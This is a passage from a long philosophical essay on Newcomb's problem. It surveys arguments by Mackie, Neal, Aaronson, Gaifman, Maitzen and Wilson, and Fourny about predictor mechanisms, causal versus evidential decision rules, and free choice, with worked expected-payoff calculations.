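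Mackie bases his claim that nothing fits the whole specification on this survey, and concludes that the paradoxical situation "is of a kind that simply cannot occur". Most of the methods clearly fail part of the specification. With a trapdoor, the contents are not settled before you choose. Repeated play gives you a motive beyond this round's money. Under unfailing hypnosis you have no open choice, and a lucky seer has no skill. Mackie's argument by elimination is weakest for the method most like ordinary prediction, in which the seer reads character well but not perfectly. It is much less clear which part of the specification this method fails, because the contents are settled, the seer is skilled, and some people do act against its prediction. Mackie can reply that two-boxing is simply correct there, so nothing paradoxical remains, but a defender of the evidential rule would not accept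 that answer.

### How much doubt it takes to change the causal answer

People can be influenced by the idea of a trapdoor without quite believing in one. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that people doubt the puzzle's stipulations. They are told that their choice cannot affect the box, but also that the predictor almost never fails, so they may keep some suspicion that their choice does affect it. That suspicion can make even a two-boxer's rule favor taking one box.

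Let c be the probability you give to the idea that your choice controls the contents, so that the million will be there if you take one box and will not be there if you take both. With probability 1 − c, the contents really are settled, and in that case the box is full with probability p. The causal expected payoffs are:

One box: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000.

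The terms containing p are the same for both acts, so they cancel. One-boxing is better when c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means when c is above 0.1 percent. At c = 1 percent, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $9,000 higher. A person who is 99 percent sure that their choice can't affect what is in the box should therefore take one box, and can reach that answer by purely causal reasoning.

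Some people do doubt that the predictor only predicts. The philosopher Phyllis McKay, as Neal reports, wondered whether someone facing an apparent Newcomb problem might have reason to believe that their choice influences the past. She decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a predictor that had played hundreds of times without an error. One reader replied that after a hundred successes he might suspect a good stage magician. Another would take one box because it is simpler to believe that the predictor can change the contents afterward than that it can simulate a whole person. These two comments show that a perfect record can easily raise suspicion, though not how common that suspicion is.

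The threshold for c is the visible sum divided by the hidden one, so Mackie's smaller prize raises it from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The change has little effect on the evidential rule, which still favors one box at an accuracy of 0.99, with an expected payoff of $9,900 against $1,100. An experimenter could therefore vary the prize to separate people who one-box because they suspect a trick from people who accept the evidential argument. With the smaller prize, people who one-boxed only because of a suspicion between 0.1 and 10 percent should switch to both boxes.

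Shafir and Tversky's experiment gives a little evidence here. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their preference from their answers to several dozen earlier questions. To rule out a late change, they had each participant tell the experimenter their choice before pressing a key to see the result. The visible prize was 20 points and the hidden one 250, so a participant had causal grounds to take one box only if they saw more than an 8 percent chance that their choice could still affect the hidden prize. Some of the 65 percent who took one box may have been that suspicious of the experimenters, but a faint doubt cannot explain the result.

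Doubt also cannot explain why someone like Ahmed defends the evidential rule, since he accepts that the choice has no effect on the box. Ninan's point can explain much of the popular appeal of one-boxing, but it does not resolve the philosophical disagreement.

### Bermúdez's challenge

In his 2018 challenge, Bermúdez asked for "a convincing explanation of how and why" a rational person could take the choice as good evidence of what is in the box without thinking that the choice affects the contents.

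As Coelho explains in a blog post, Bermúdez insists that Newcomb's problem is a dilemma for the person choosing, who must be able to see, as an observer can, that the evidential and causal rules conflict. To work out what each rule recommends, you must know what you want and believe. But suppose the predictor succeeds because some earlier cause shapes people's wants and beliefs. Since you already know yours when you choose, your choice gives you no further evidence about that cause or about the box, so you no longer have an evidential reason to leave the $1,000.

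Coelho goes further and argues that anyone who thinks they face Newcomb's problem is mistaken. He adopts the philosopher Terence Horgan's idea that you need "act-independent" knowledge of the predictor's success, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act you will perform. Coelho objects that you can know your act will match the prediction only if you know both the act and the prediction, or know a law that links their causes. You have nothing to decide if such a law fixes your act whatever you think, but if it leaves the outcome to your deliberation, you no longer know that the act and the prediction will match.

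This is a stronger objection to certainty than to a probability of 0.8. A teacher can know that most pupils will make a certain mistake without knowing which ones or preventing anyone from thinking. Similarly, a statistical link can make a match likely while leaving your deliberation open. Bermúdez reasonably wants an explanation of how such a link could apply to you after you have considered everything you know about yourself.

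### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal answers the challenge with a predictor that has no unusual powers. It sorts people into 16 categories using four facts and looks up how others in the same category have chosen. The facts are whether a person was born in North America, has ever taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimeters tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. These facts need not cause anyone's choice. Height, for example, might help only because it correlates with sex, and men and women might choose differently.

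The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each category, which usually makes the predictor more accurate for one choice than for the other. In one of Neal's examples, put in terms of 1,000 people, 5 percent of the 800 people in one category take one box, as do 55 percent of the 200 in another. The larger category then has 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the smaller has 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. A predictor that goes with the majority in each category correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73 percent, and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89 percent.

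The predictor can make its accuracy equal for one-boxers and two-boxers by adding some randomness. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the larger one, it correctly predicts the choices of 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. With the usual prizes, the expected payoff under the evidential rule is then $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

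To do this, the predictor needs to know how people in each category really choose. Neal doubts that a survey would work, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with a million dollars at stake. His predictor instead lies to a sample of people, telling them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy, and perhaps bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants. It then checks whether the choices it observes would let it predict as accurately as it claimed. If not, it finds new people and tries again, claiming a lower accuracy. Once the claimed and achievable accuracies match, it can start running the problem for real. It may still need to give the first real participants some false evidence, but it can show later ones a true record.

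More facts about each person should improve the predictions, but the number of categories soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, and counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of people. Neal suggests fitting a simpler statistical model and then grouping people by their estimated chance of one-boxing, such as 0 to 10 percent or 10 to 20 percent. A fresh sample would show how often people in each group actually one-box, even if the model's estimates were rough.

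Nobody has built the predictor, so Neal has no measured accuracy for it. He considers it "pretty much certain" that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would give an accuracy well above the 0.5005 that the evidential rule needs. He admits it is logically possible that no claimed accuracy above that level would turn out to be true, since people might choose differently after hearing each new figure. After their experiment, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have predicted 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers from their earlier answers. As Neal says, these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky selected and tested it on the same 40 people.

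A predictor that relies on a single crude fact can be as much as 94 percent accurate if one-boxers are rare and concentrated in one group. In another of Neal's examples, one-boxers make up 40 percent of a category containing a tenth of the population, and there are none outside it. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94 percent of that category and for nobody else, which makes it 94 percent accurate for each choice. Most of its one-boxing forecasts are wrong, but the evidential rule does not use the error rate among those forecasts.

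### What the participants know

The participants must not know too much about the scheme. If you know your category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people in it, you are in the same position as Cassandra's philosophy student, and both rules recommend taking both boxes.

The easiest solution is to use categories that people can't place themselves in, such as those based on brain volume or gene variants. You could then know the size of every category, the share of one-boxers in each and the predictor's whole procedure. Your choice would still be evidence about which category you belong to, as long as nothing else distinguishes you. Taking one box makes it more likely that you are in a category with a high share of one-boxers, and therefore that the predictor filled your box. Neal calculates that the probabilities match the advertised accuracy exactly.

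The evidential rule can also recommend one box when you know your category, provided that you don't know how its members tend to choose. Your choice then works like a sample of one from that category. If you take one box, you should raise your estimate of how many members do the same, and so the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing for you. Suppose the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, you know its two categories contain 80 and 20 percent of the population, and you start with no opinion about how either group chooses. Neal calculates that you should expect an accuracy of about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller. The evidential rule still recommends one box in both.

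This gives Bermúdez much of the explanation he asked for. Everyone in the problem wants money and believes the same things about the setup, so people who choose differently must be reasoning differently, or following the same reasoning with different success. You can know what you want without knowing what conclusion you will reach or how typical your reasoning is of your category. The remaining difficulty is that people's private knowledge about themselves may make them feel exceptional. Neal suggests that the predictor make this harder by keeping its categories secret and narrow. He claims only that one can easily imagine this working.

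The 0.1 percent threshold is also a problem for Neal. His participants must have evidence strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being wrong about the setup. But if the predictor began by deceiving people and bribing witnesses, participants may still put the chance of a trick above one in a thousand, and causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. Neal could fix this by making the hidden prize only ten times the visible one, a ratio he mentions in another context. Evidential decision theory would then recommend one box if the predictor's accuracy were above 0.55, which a 0.7 predictor satisfies, while causal decision theory would recommend it only if a participant put the chance of a trick above 10 percent.

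### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal asks readers to picture what makes the predictor accurate. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians, who have all read *Peer Gynt*, and Italians, who have all read *The Divine Comedy*. The two groups differ in their churches, dinners and family ties, and perhaps in how they approach a hard decision. The predictor might have church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or everyone's bowling scores, and it somehow reaches an accuracy of 0.8.

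Suppose you are about to take both boxes and expect, with probability 0.8, to find the opaque one empty. You may not know why. A book may have influenced both you and the people whose choices the predictor studied, or you and they may share a religious upbringing. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how these influences worked, you would see that they had taken effect before you sat down, and you would take the extra $1,000. Since this is true however the influences work, he concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know how they work.

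The philosopher John Pollock gave a simpler version of the argument, which Neal discusses. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. Before choosing, you can pay $500 for a test that tells you which variant you have. If you have the one-boxing variant, the million is in the opaque box, and if you have the other, that box is empty. You should take both boxes in either case, so there seems to be no point in paying for the test, or in waiting for its result before taking both.

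Ahmed rejects the last step. Your choice is a sign of which variant you have, and so of what is in the box, only until you learn the test result. He sees no inconsistency in taking one box before then and both boxes afterwards, because the information changes the problem you face.

His answer is consistent, but it can commit him to refusing a free test. Suppose that the two variants are equally common, that the predictor's accuracy is 0.8, and that agreeing to take the test tells you nothing about your variant. If you take one box untested, your expected payoff under the evidential rule is $800,000. If you take the test and then both boxes, it is the average of $1,001,000 and $1,000, or $501,000. The rule therefore favors refusing the test. A two-boxer will find it absurd to avoid harmless information about a box whose contents are settled. A one-boxer can reply that people who skip the test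 and take one box leave with more money on average. Both know how the predictor works, so a fuller description of its method will not settle which of them is right.

Neal thinks one-boxers fail to apply the argument because real influences are too many and too obscure to picture. He uses Shafir and Tversky's term "quasi-magical thinking" for choosing, under uncertainty, as if an act could cause what it only indicates. This could describe some people, as Ninan's point suggests, but it doesn't describe Ahmed well, since he explicitly discusses Pollock's single gene and disagrees about what follows.

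### If the predictor simulates you

A predictor that only sorts participants into categories has limited accuracy. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be beyond any technology. If the predictor does simulate them, he recommends taking only one box.

Aaronson had made a similar argument in his 2005 post. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so a perfect simulation of you is another copy of you. To show why a predictor would need such a simulation, he imagines choosing by a stray chain of thought. The predictor's arrogance reminds him of a counselor named Andrew at Camp Kirkville, who scolded him about candy bars. "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" has 27 letters, an odd number, so he takes one box. To predict that choice, the predictor would have had to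 foresee the memories too. He argues that if you can let your choice depend on anything in your mind, whoever can predict the choice can predict everything else about you.

You therefore can't tell whether you are the person in front of the boxes or the copy in the simulation. Pinching yourself won't help, because the copy also pinches itself and feels the same thing. If you are the copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

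This changes the causal calculation. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the original, and either way you want the original to end up with as much money as possible. If you are the copy, taking one box brings the original $1,000,000. If you are the original, taking both gains you $1,000. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $500, counting only what each act causes. Under the causal rule, you should take one box as long as your probability of being the copy is above about 0.1 percent.

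This needs no influence on the past, because the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box and its choice affects the contents through ordinary causation. But then you can't be sure that the contents are settled when you choose. Neal acknowledges that one might think this breaks the conditions of Newcomb's problem. If it does, simulation belongs with the trapdoor, among the methods for which the evidential and causal rules agree. A two-boxer can accept Aaronson's advice without giving up causal decision theory, so the advice doesn't show that the evidential rule is right about predictors that rely on categories.

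Neal's argument also depends on functionalism, the disputable view that a mind consists in what its parts do and not in what they are made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of your thoughts would be conscious. If the simulation had no experiences, you could conclude from having experiences that you are the original.

Neal adds that unreliable simulations could make it best to choose at random. Suppose the predictor runs five simulations and goes by the majority, and you and each copy independently take both boxes with probability 0.005. Three or more copies will take both boxes about once in 800,000 times, at an average cost of $1.25. The original will sometimes get the extra $1,000, which is worth $5 on average. Taking both boxes at random with this small probability is therefore slightly better than always taking one.

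### Does predicting one choice require a copy?

Several of Aaronson's readers doubted that the predictor would have to simulate your whole brain. One, Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only which box you will take, not your inner feelings, so simulating a small part of your brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any feeling or memory you liked. Another reader questioned whether people can do this, since they have limited powers of computation and may not be able to base a decision on just any part of their experience.

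Aaronson then argued more carefully that the predictor must be able to forecast the choice and whatever else the choice might be sensitive to, and must therefore create another instance of you, at least for the moment of choosing. The need for a detailed simulation may still vary from person to person. Someone who does count letters in childhood memories to make the choice may be very hard to predict without one, though someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years probably isn't. Wolfgang made the same point by joking that once Aaronson's own solution becomes famous, the predictor need only check whether you know it and accept it.

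Neal's predictors show that a predictor can do well above chance without a copy of the person it predicts. Aaronson's letter-counting example shows at most that predicting a determined eccentric requires a copy. Neither establishes how accurate a predictor could become without one. Neal's claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is a judgment about the complexity of human brains, and it might not hold for a predictor that dealt only with people whose views were firm and well known.

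Another of Aaronson's readers, Boaz, compared the choice to picking a circuit for a computer to run and then giving that circuit to the predictor. You would want to hand over one that takes one box. The comparison fits someone who chooses before the predictor looks, but not someone who is still deciding after the box has been filled. Neal excludes artificial intelligences from the standard problem by requiring the participants to be human.

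### Telling people to ignore the mechanism

The puzzle returned to public discussion in March 2026, when the YouTube channel Veritasium made a video about it and another science channel, MinutePhysics, responded. Audiences like these will ask how the predictor works, and a presenter who tells them not to worry about that could be understood in two ways. The advice may mean that the details don't matter because nothing you do now can affect what is in the box. Or it may mean that only the predictor's record matters, and that you needn't ask whether your choice affects what is in the box.

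A game master could simulate an infallible predictor in a role-playing game by giving $1,000,000 to players who take only the opaque box and $1,000 to players who take both. For a fallible predictor, the game master could roll dice after each choice to decide whether the prediction was right. Both rules reproduce the predictor's record exactly, but they also make the choice affect the prize, so even two-boxers would take one box in this game. Someone who hears "only the record matters" may reasonably imagine a game like this and wonder why anyone would want both boxes.

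Leaving the predictor's method unspecified can change a two-boxer's answer even when everybody understands the story. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that the predictor reads your character, and you give the remaining 1 percent to a full simulation, in which case you are equally likely to be the original or the copy. Your probability of being the copy is then 0.5 percent. One-boxing gains an expected 0.005 × $1,000,000, or $5,000, because the copy's choice determines what goes in the box. It costs an expected 0.995 × $1,000, or $995, because the original gives up the extra $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing, but it recommends two-boxing if the presenter says that the predictor uses school records and restaurant orders.

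Leaving out the predictor's method matters less for the evidential rule, which depends only on the predictor's accuracy for you. Some information about the method is still necessary, because the advertised accuracy would be irrelevant to your choice if it came from luck or from a category you can identify. But you can apply the evidential rule without knowing whether your choice affects the box, while the causal answer depends on that fact. A poll that omits the method will therefore group convinced evidential theorists with people who suspect a trick, people who think they may be simulations, and people who imagine the game master's version.

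To find out which rule people accept, the presenter would have to tell them that the predictor filled the box yesterday, using facts about people like them, and that nothing they do today can change its contents. Making the hidden prize $10,000 instead of $1,000,000 would also help, because few audiences will believe in a nearly infallible predictor enough to put the chance of a trick below one in a thousand, but many might put it below one in ten.

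## Whether a predicted choice is still a choice

Someone may object that if the predictor filled the box yesterday, using facts about people like them, they aren't choosing anything today. Aaronson calls people who respond this way "the Wittgensteins", a third camp beside the one-boxers and the two-boxers, and admits that he used to belong to it. They think the setup contradicts itself because it includes both a predictor and a choice, and if the predictor exists, you have no free will and so make no choice.

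The economist Ken Binmore uses game theory to argue that Newcomb's problem cannot combine a free choice with a guaranteed prediction made in advance. A description of a game must specify who moves when, what each player knows at that point and which moves are open. If the predictor moves first and you move second without seeing what it did, you can take one box or both, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The game can therefore end in four ways, and in two of them the prediction is wrong. Guaranteeing a correct prediction would mean deleting those two endings, but then you would have only one move open after each forecast and would no longer be choosing. If you move first instead, the predictor can easily be right, but it no longer fills the box in advance.

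This is a sound objection to writing the predictor's success into the rules. But the rules of a game specify what players may do, not what they will do. The rules of chess allow a grandmaster to give away her queen in the first few moves, though you can be almost certain that she won't. If a predictor succeeds because it knows how people tend to play, all four endings are still possible. If it is right 90 percent of the time, one game in ten ends with a wrong prediction.

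### An agent who does the opposite

The contradiction is real in one version of the story. Suppose the usually opaque box is made of glass, so you can tell what was predicted by looking inside, and you are determined to prove the predictor wrong. You will take both boxes if you see the million, and only the empty box if you see nothing.

| Forecast | What you see in the glass box | What you take | What you get | Was the forecast right? |
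|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | No |
| Two-boxing | Nothing | The empty box | $0 | No |

If you plan to do the opposite of whatever forecast you see, even a predictor that knows your plan will fail, because neither of the forecasts it can make will come true. Requiring less accuracy of the predictor doesn't help much. If you carry out the plan with probability 0.9, whichever forecast you see, the predictor can be right at most 10 percent of the time.

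If the box is covered, you may still want to do the opposite of the forecast, but you don't know which act that is. You have to choose on other grounds, and the predictor may be able to foresee your choice.

Your behavior can be described as a function that takes a forecast and returns a choice. With two forecasts and two acts, only four functions are possible: always take one box, always take both, do what was forecast, and do the opposite. A correct forecast is a fixed point of the function, meaning that the function returns the same act that was forecast. Doing the opposite is the only one of the four functions without a fixed point. When you can't see the forecast, your choice can't vary with it, so only the first two functions remain, and each has a fixed point that a good predictor could find.

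Hiding a prediction doesn't stop you from making it wrong if you can work it out yourself. The philosophy student on Cassandra's game show could work it out, and so could have made it wrong by taking one box. Someone with a copy of the predictor's program and all its data might try to do the same by running the program. But the program would then have to predict a person who is running that same program, and the calculation might never finish. This problem doesn't arise in the usual version of the story, because you don't have the program.

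### Being predictable and being able to do otherwise

If a forecast is correct, you will not act otherwise, but it doesn't follow that you could not. A Wittgensteinian may say that even a hidden forecast leaves you unable to do anything else, but this confuses "will not" with "could not". If you offer a friend a $100 bill or a $10 bill, you can be very confident that she will take the $100. She still chooses it, and you can predict her choice because she has a good reason to take it and responds to that reason.

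Neal says that his participants are free "in the ordinary sense", and people may be free in this sense even if something determines what they do. He credits the philosopher James Joyce (2018) with a fuller account of how such freedom is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem. Drescher (2006) uses computational models to argue more generally that people can make genuine choices in a wholly mechanical, even deterministic, universe.

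Mackie thought the question of what to do was "idle" if your character had already fixed your choice, though Neal notes that he softened this for predictors that sometimes err. Mackie is easier to answer when the predictor is imperfect, because some people visibly act against the forecast. In the example of the cautious and bold visitors, 50 of the 500 cautious ones took both boxes. But the same answer applies to the other 450, who may have thought just as hard and whose thinking helped lead them to take one box. Even if some earlier fact settled how their thinking would go, they still had to do it to reach their choice.

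A version of the charge that circulated online in 2025 holds that you are not free in doing something if somebody can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent them. A forecast that you will get out of bed tomorrow doesn't show that you lack freedom, because you aren't trying to make it wrong. But suppose somebody bets you $100,000 that they can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and over a month they are right more than 75 percent of the time. You had a strong motive to be unpredictable and you failed, so on this view you were not choosing freely. Newcomb's problem then splits into two easy cases: if you are free, you should take both boxes, since you can depart from whatever pattern the predictor relied on, and if you aren't, you have no decision to make.

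The bet seems to measure how well you can act at random, rather than whether you made a choice. Most people are bad at acting at random, and flipping a coin would have saved you the $100,000. Someone who gets out on the left because she has used the right side for three days running is easy to predict, but she has still decided where to get out. The test also doesn't fit Newcomb's problem very well, because few of the players are trying to be unpredictable, and one-boxers hope the prediction is right. A predictor could therefore be right about 90 percent of them and still do badly against people determined to defeat it.

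What a forecast shows depends on how early it is made. Slezak suggests that an experimenter could imitate the demon with scalp electrodes, which pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. By then the decision is probably under way, so the electrodes would be detecting it more than predicting it. Neal calls so short an interval "ridiculous", since people need time to deliberate after the box is filled. Viger and colleagues compare the decision to a golf swing, an extended process that has to cohere with the player's other psychological states, and use this to explain how the choice and the prediction share a cause. Neal objects that an account on which the choice is already taking shape before the prediction contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one.

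### Choosing at random

If you toss a fair coin to decide, a predictor that can't foresee the toss will be right only half the time. Your ability to do this doesn't refute the predictor, because its 90 percent record covers only the people it has already met. It could not have built up that record if all of them had tossed coins, so most of them did not, even though they all could have.

Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to base your choice on a random event, such as a coin toss. This rule doesn't follow from the predictor's accuracy, and other rules are possible. Suppose someone uses a weighted coin that tells her to take one box with probability 0.51 and both with probability 0.49, and the predictor knows about the coin but not how it will land.

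| How the predictor treats her | Probability that the box is full | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It goes by the likelier result | 1 | $1,000,490 |
| It fills the box with the same probability as the coin | 0.51 | $510,490 |
| It leaves the box empty (Nozick's rule) | 0 | $490 |

A person whom the predictor correctly expects to take one box gets $1,000,000. So the coin pays only if the predictor goes by the likelier result, and Nozick's rule closes that loophole. Aaronson closes it less harshly, with the policy in the middle row. If you take one box with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, your expected payoff is

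1,000,000 × p² + 1,001,000 × p(1 − p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)²,

which simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p). This is largest when p is 1, so somebody who was tempted by one-boxing gains nothing from the coin.

None of these policies will persuade a two-boxer. Once the box is filled, flipping the coin yields an average of $490 from the transparent box, while taking both boxes outright yields $1,000. Nozick's rule therefore affects whether randomizing is an attractive third option, but it leaves the original two arguments unchanged, and forbidding coins would serve the same purpose.

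Tossing a coin probably does not make a choice freer either. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues that someone who decides to toss a coin has already chosen, and that what follows only carries out that choice. He says the same of deciding on impulse. As a substitute for a coin, he suggests thinking of two numbers up to 100, dividing one by the other, adding the first two decimal digits, and answering yes if the total is divisible by 3.

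### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can say what the player's situation is, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

Someone who faces the two boxes without believing that their contents depend on a prediction should take both, because they have no reason to leave $1,000 behind. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the person believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take.

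So they add the belief, and then ask which circumstances the words "how many boxes you will take" refer to. These must be circumstances in which you believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take, because the answer is trivial for a person without that belief. But this longer description ends with the same words, so the same question comes up again, and each answer makes the description longer without finishing it.

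You could stop by taking the words to mean "two boxes". You would then believe that the predictor had forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, and again you should obviously take both. Since Newcomb's problem is not supposed to be that easy, Maitzen and Wilson conclude that its circumstances would take infinitely many words to describe. They say this is true however reliable the predictor is, whatever it bases its forecast on and however much money is in the boxes.

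A regress, or endless series, is vicious only if you need the later steps before you can have the first one. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but you can understand a weather report without going through the series.

You don't seem to need to list the circumstances of a choice to identify which choice is being predicted. Suppose a magician gives you a sealed envelope and tells you that it contains the name of the card you are about to call out. You know she means the card you will say aloud in a moment, even though she hasn't listed the circumstances in which you will say it. One of those circumstances is your belief that the envelope contains a forecast, but she doesn't have to mention that belief for you to understand her. "The number of boxes you will take this afternoon" works in the same way.

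The words also don't reduce to "two boxes" if you leave them unexpanded. You can believe that a friend has bet on the winner of a race without believing that she bet on any particular horse. Maitzen and Wilson consider a comparison with an omniscient God who foreknows your actions, and reply that they would not claim to comprehend that case either, but it is harder to say the same about the magician's envelope.

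The situation is still somewhat circular, because believing that someone has predicted you may change what you do, and a good predictor has to allow for this. Forecasters can sometimes handle such effects with ordinary algebra. Suppose a party will get 40 percent of the vote plus a fifth of whatever share a pollster publishes for it. She could correct her forecast for its own effect, then for the effect of that correction, and so on without end (40 + 8 + 1.6 + 0.32 + ...). But she can also solve x = 40 + 0.2x, publish 50 percent, and be right. Neal's predictor looks for a similar number by trial, changing the accuracy it claims until the claim comes true.

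Maitzen and Wilson argue that if Newcomb's problem were stated using only probabilities, without a prediction, the regress would arise in the probabilities. The probability that the box is full given that a player takes only that box (one-boxes) equals the probability of both together divided by the probability that she one-boxes, so it is undefined if that divisor is zero. A rational player, they say, gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless she already accepts that the box is likely to be full if she one-boxes. But she can accept this only if she has already given one-boxing a probability above zero.

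The two beliefs depend on each other, but she can hold both at once, and neither has to come first. For example, she might start out 1 percent confident that she will take one box, and 0.9 percent confident that she will take one box and find it full. Her conditional probability that the box is full, given that she takes one box, is then 0.9. She could base these figures on the predictor's record with other people and some ordinary doubt about what she will decide.

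Maitzen and Wilson find a related regress in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The regress is more serious there if each player wants to act on a forecast of the other's forecast. *Timeless Decision Theory*, an online post about unsolved problems in decision theory, suggests that players in identical positions can end the regress by expecting each other to reach the same conclusion, and asks whether any general method exists for players whose positions differ. In Newcomb's problem, only one party is working out what to do. You are told how the predictor will respond to each forecast, so you don't have to reason about its strategy.

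### The comparison with the liar

Maitzen and Wilson compare the puzzle to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. On one common view that sentence only looks meaningful, and they think the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Slezak replies that a meaningless sentence could not be paradoxical. He regards the regress as a symptom of a circle that people can understand perfectly well, and he sets out the circle in two premises. The player chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever the player chooses. Together they imply that the player chooses the opposite of whatever the player chooses.

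These premises contradict each other, but the first describes the contrary agent with the glass box and is not part of Newcomb's problem. That agent can follow such a plan only by seeing the forecast. Combining the premises also requires a demon that never errs, but Slezak's demon is right 95 percent of the time.

One might defend the first premise by saying that the player's reasoning pushes them toward it, but that reasoning leads to at most one change of mind. Suppose you decide to take one box, conclude that it is probably full, and are tempted to switch to both. Once you lean toward both, you should expect the box to be empty, and a true contrary agent would switch back. A two-boxer has no reason to do that, because an empty box and $1,000 are better than an empty box alone. Someone who follows the evidential rule doesn't make even the first switch.

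Gaifman builds a closer analogue of the liar paradox. Adam can take one or two boxes, each containing $10. A perfectly trustworthy man has promised him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking $10 instead of $20 looks irrational, so Adam reaches for one box. But if taking one box gets him the bonus, it is highly rational, and so it doesn't get him the bonus. The same thing happens if he then tries taking two boxes as the irrational act. Gaifman concludes that Adam can't use the promise as a reason while he deliberates, and so should ignore it and take the $20.

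In another of his examples, a prediction creates the circle. Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. An expert called Cassandra, unconnected with the game show, warns her that the friend probably won't keep his promise to repay with interest, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve weights expert opinion by its track record. If she gives Cassandra's view a weight of 0.8 and her own earlier view 0.2, lending has an expected value of −0.86 on her scale, so she should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra's second prediction false. If that lowers the weight she gives Cassandra's view to 0.7, the expected value becomes 0.36, and she should lend. Lending makes the prediction true, which raises the weight again, so she should refuse.

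Gaifman draws a general rule from these cases. Your reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to your choosing it, except when what matters is how somebody else will see your choice. So you can't use a forecast of your own choice as a reason for making it. Eve should therefore listen to the warning about her friend and disregard the prediction about herself.

Gaifman does not reject Newcomb's problem on the same grounds. He says that the perfect predictor introduces a "redundant cycle", but he finds that the conflict remains when he removes the predictor. In his version, a past event determines whether the box is full, and nobody forecasts anything. Eve has played and watched many rounds, and she has seen that the event had nearly always happened when people took one box and had almost never happened when they took both. If Eve judges that her choice has no bearing on the event, Gaifman's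 rule requires her to treat the two as statistically independent and take both boxes. But he doubts that she can judge this after so much contrary evidence, and in the end he would take one box.

A two-boxer will object to that last step, because "bearing" could mean either evidence or influence. Still, Gaifman's version shows that the conflict can arise without a prediction that refers to the choice, so the liar paradox can't be its source. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, also defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson.

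### Two definitions of free choice

A milder view is that both answers are correct, each for its own sense of "free". Fourny (2019) proposes this in *Contingent free choice* while discussing quantum physics, where important theorems assume that experimenters freely choose what to measure. He says Newcomb's problem is not a paradox, because the two answers "come down to the definition of free choice assumed".

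On the first definition, *independent free choice*, a free choice is independent of everything it could not have caused, so the past would have been the same whichever act you chose, and nothing in the past is correlated with your choice. On the second, *contingent free choice*, you choose freely if you could have acted otherwise, meaning that for each option there is a possible world in which you take it, though the past may be different in those worlds.

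Fourny describes a one-boxer and a two-boxer whose choices are both predicted correctly. The one-boxer believes that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. The two-boxer believes that if she had taken only one, the prediction would have been the same, and therefore wrong. Neither belief involves backward causation. The two beliefs differ over which possible world where the agent chooses differently is closest to the actual one.

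But the definitions don't quite imply the two answers. Any of the 450 cautious visitors who took one box and found the million could have taken both, as 50 other cautious people did, so their choice was free in the contingent sense. The predictor went by temperament, so if one of them had been just as cautious but taken both boxes, the million would still have been there. That visitor therefore had a reason to take both. To get one-boxing from contingent free choice, Fourny has to add that the prediction would have been correct whatever the visitor did, which he presents as an optional assumption.

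His first definition has the opposite fault of being stronger than two-boxers need. They need only the claim that the boxes' contents would have been the same if they had chosen differently. The definition requires that nothing in the past be correlated with your choice, in which case no predictor can have any skill. This was also the problem with the second of the two games in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*

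One of Fourny's own examples also suggests that the dispute is about more than a definition. A baker can give Mary a loaf, and she can then pay for it or not. If he keeps the loaf, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1, and if she doesn't pay, he gets −1 and she gets 2. On the usual assumptions she won't pay, so he keeps the loaf. Fourny assumes instead that both are rational and would have predicted each other correctly in every possible world. The baker would then have foreseen a refusal to pay and kept the loaf, so Mary can have it only if she is going to pay. Whether she pays depends on whether the two really can predict each other that well and whether she acts on what he would have foreseen, not on how "free" is defined.

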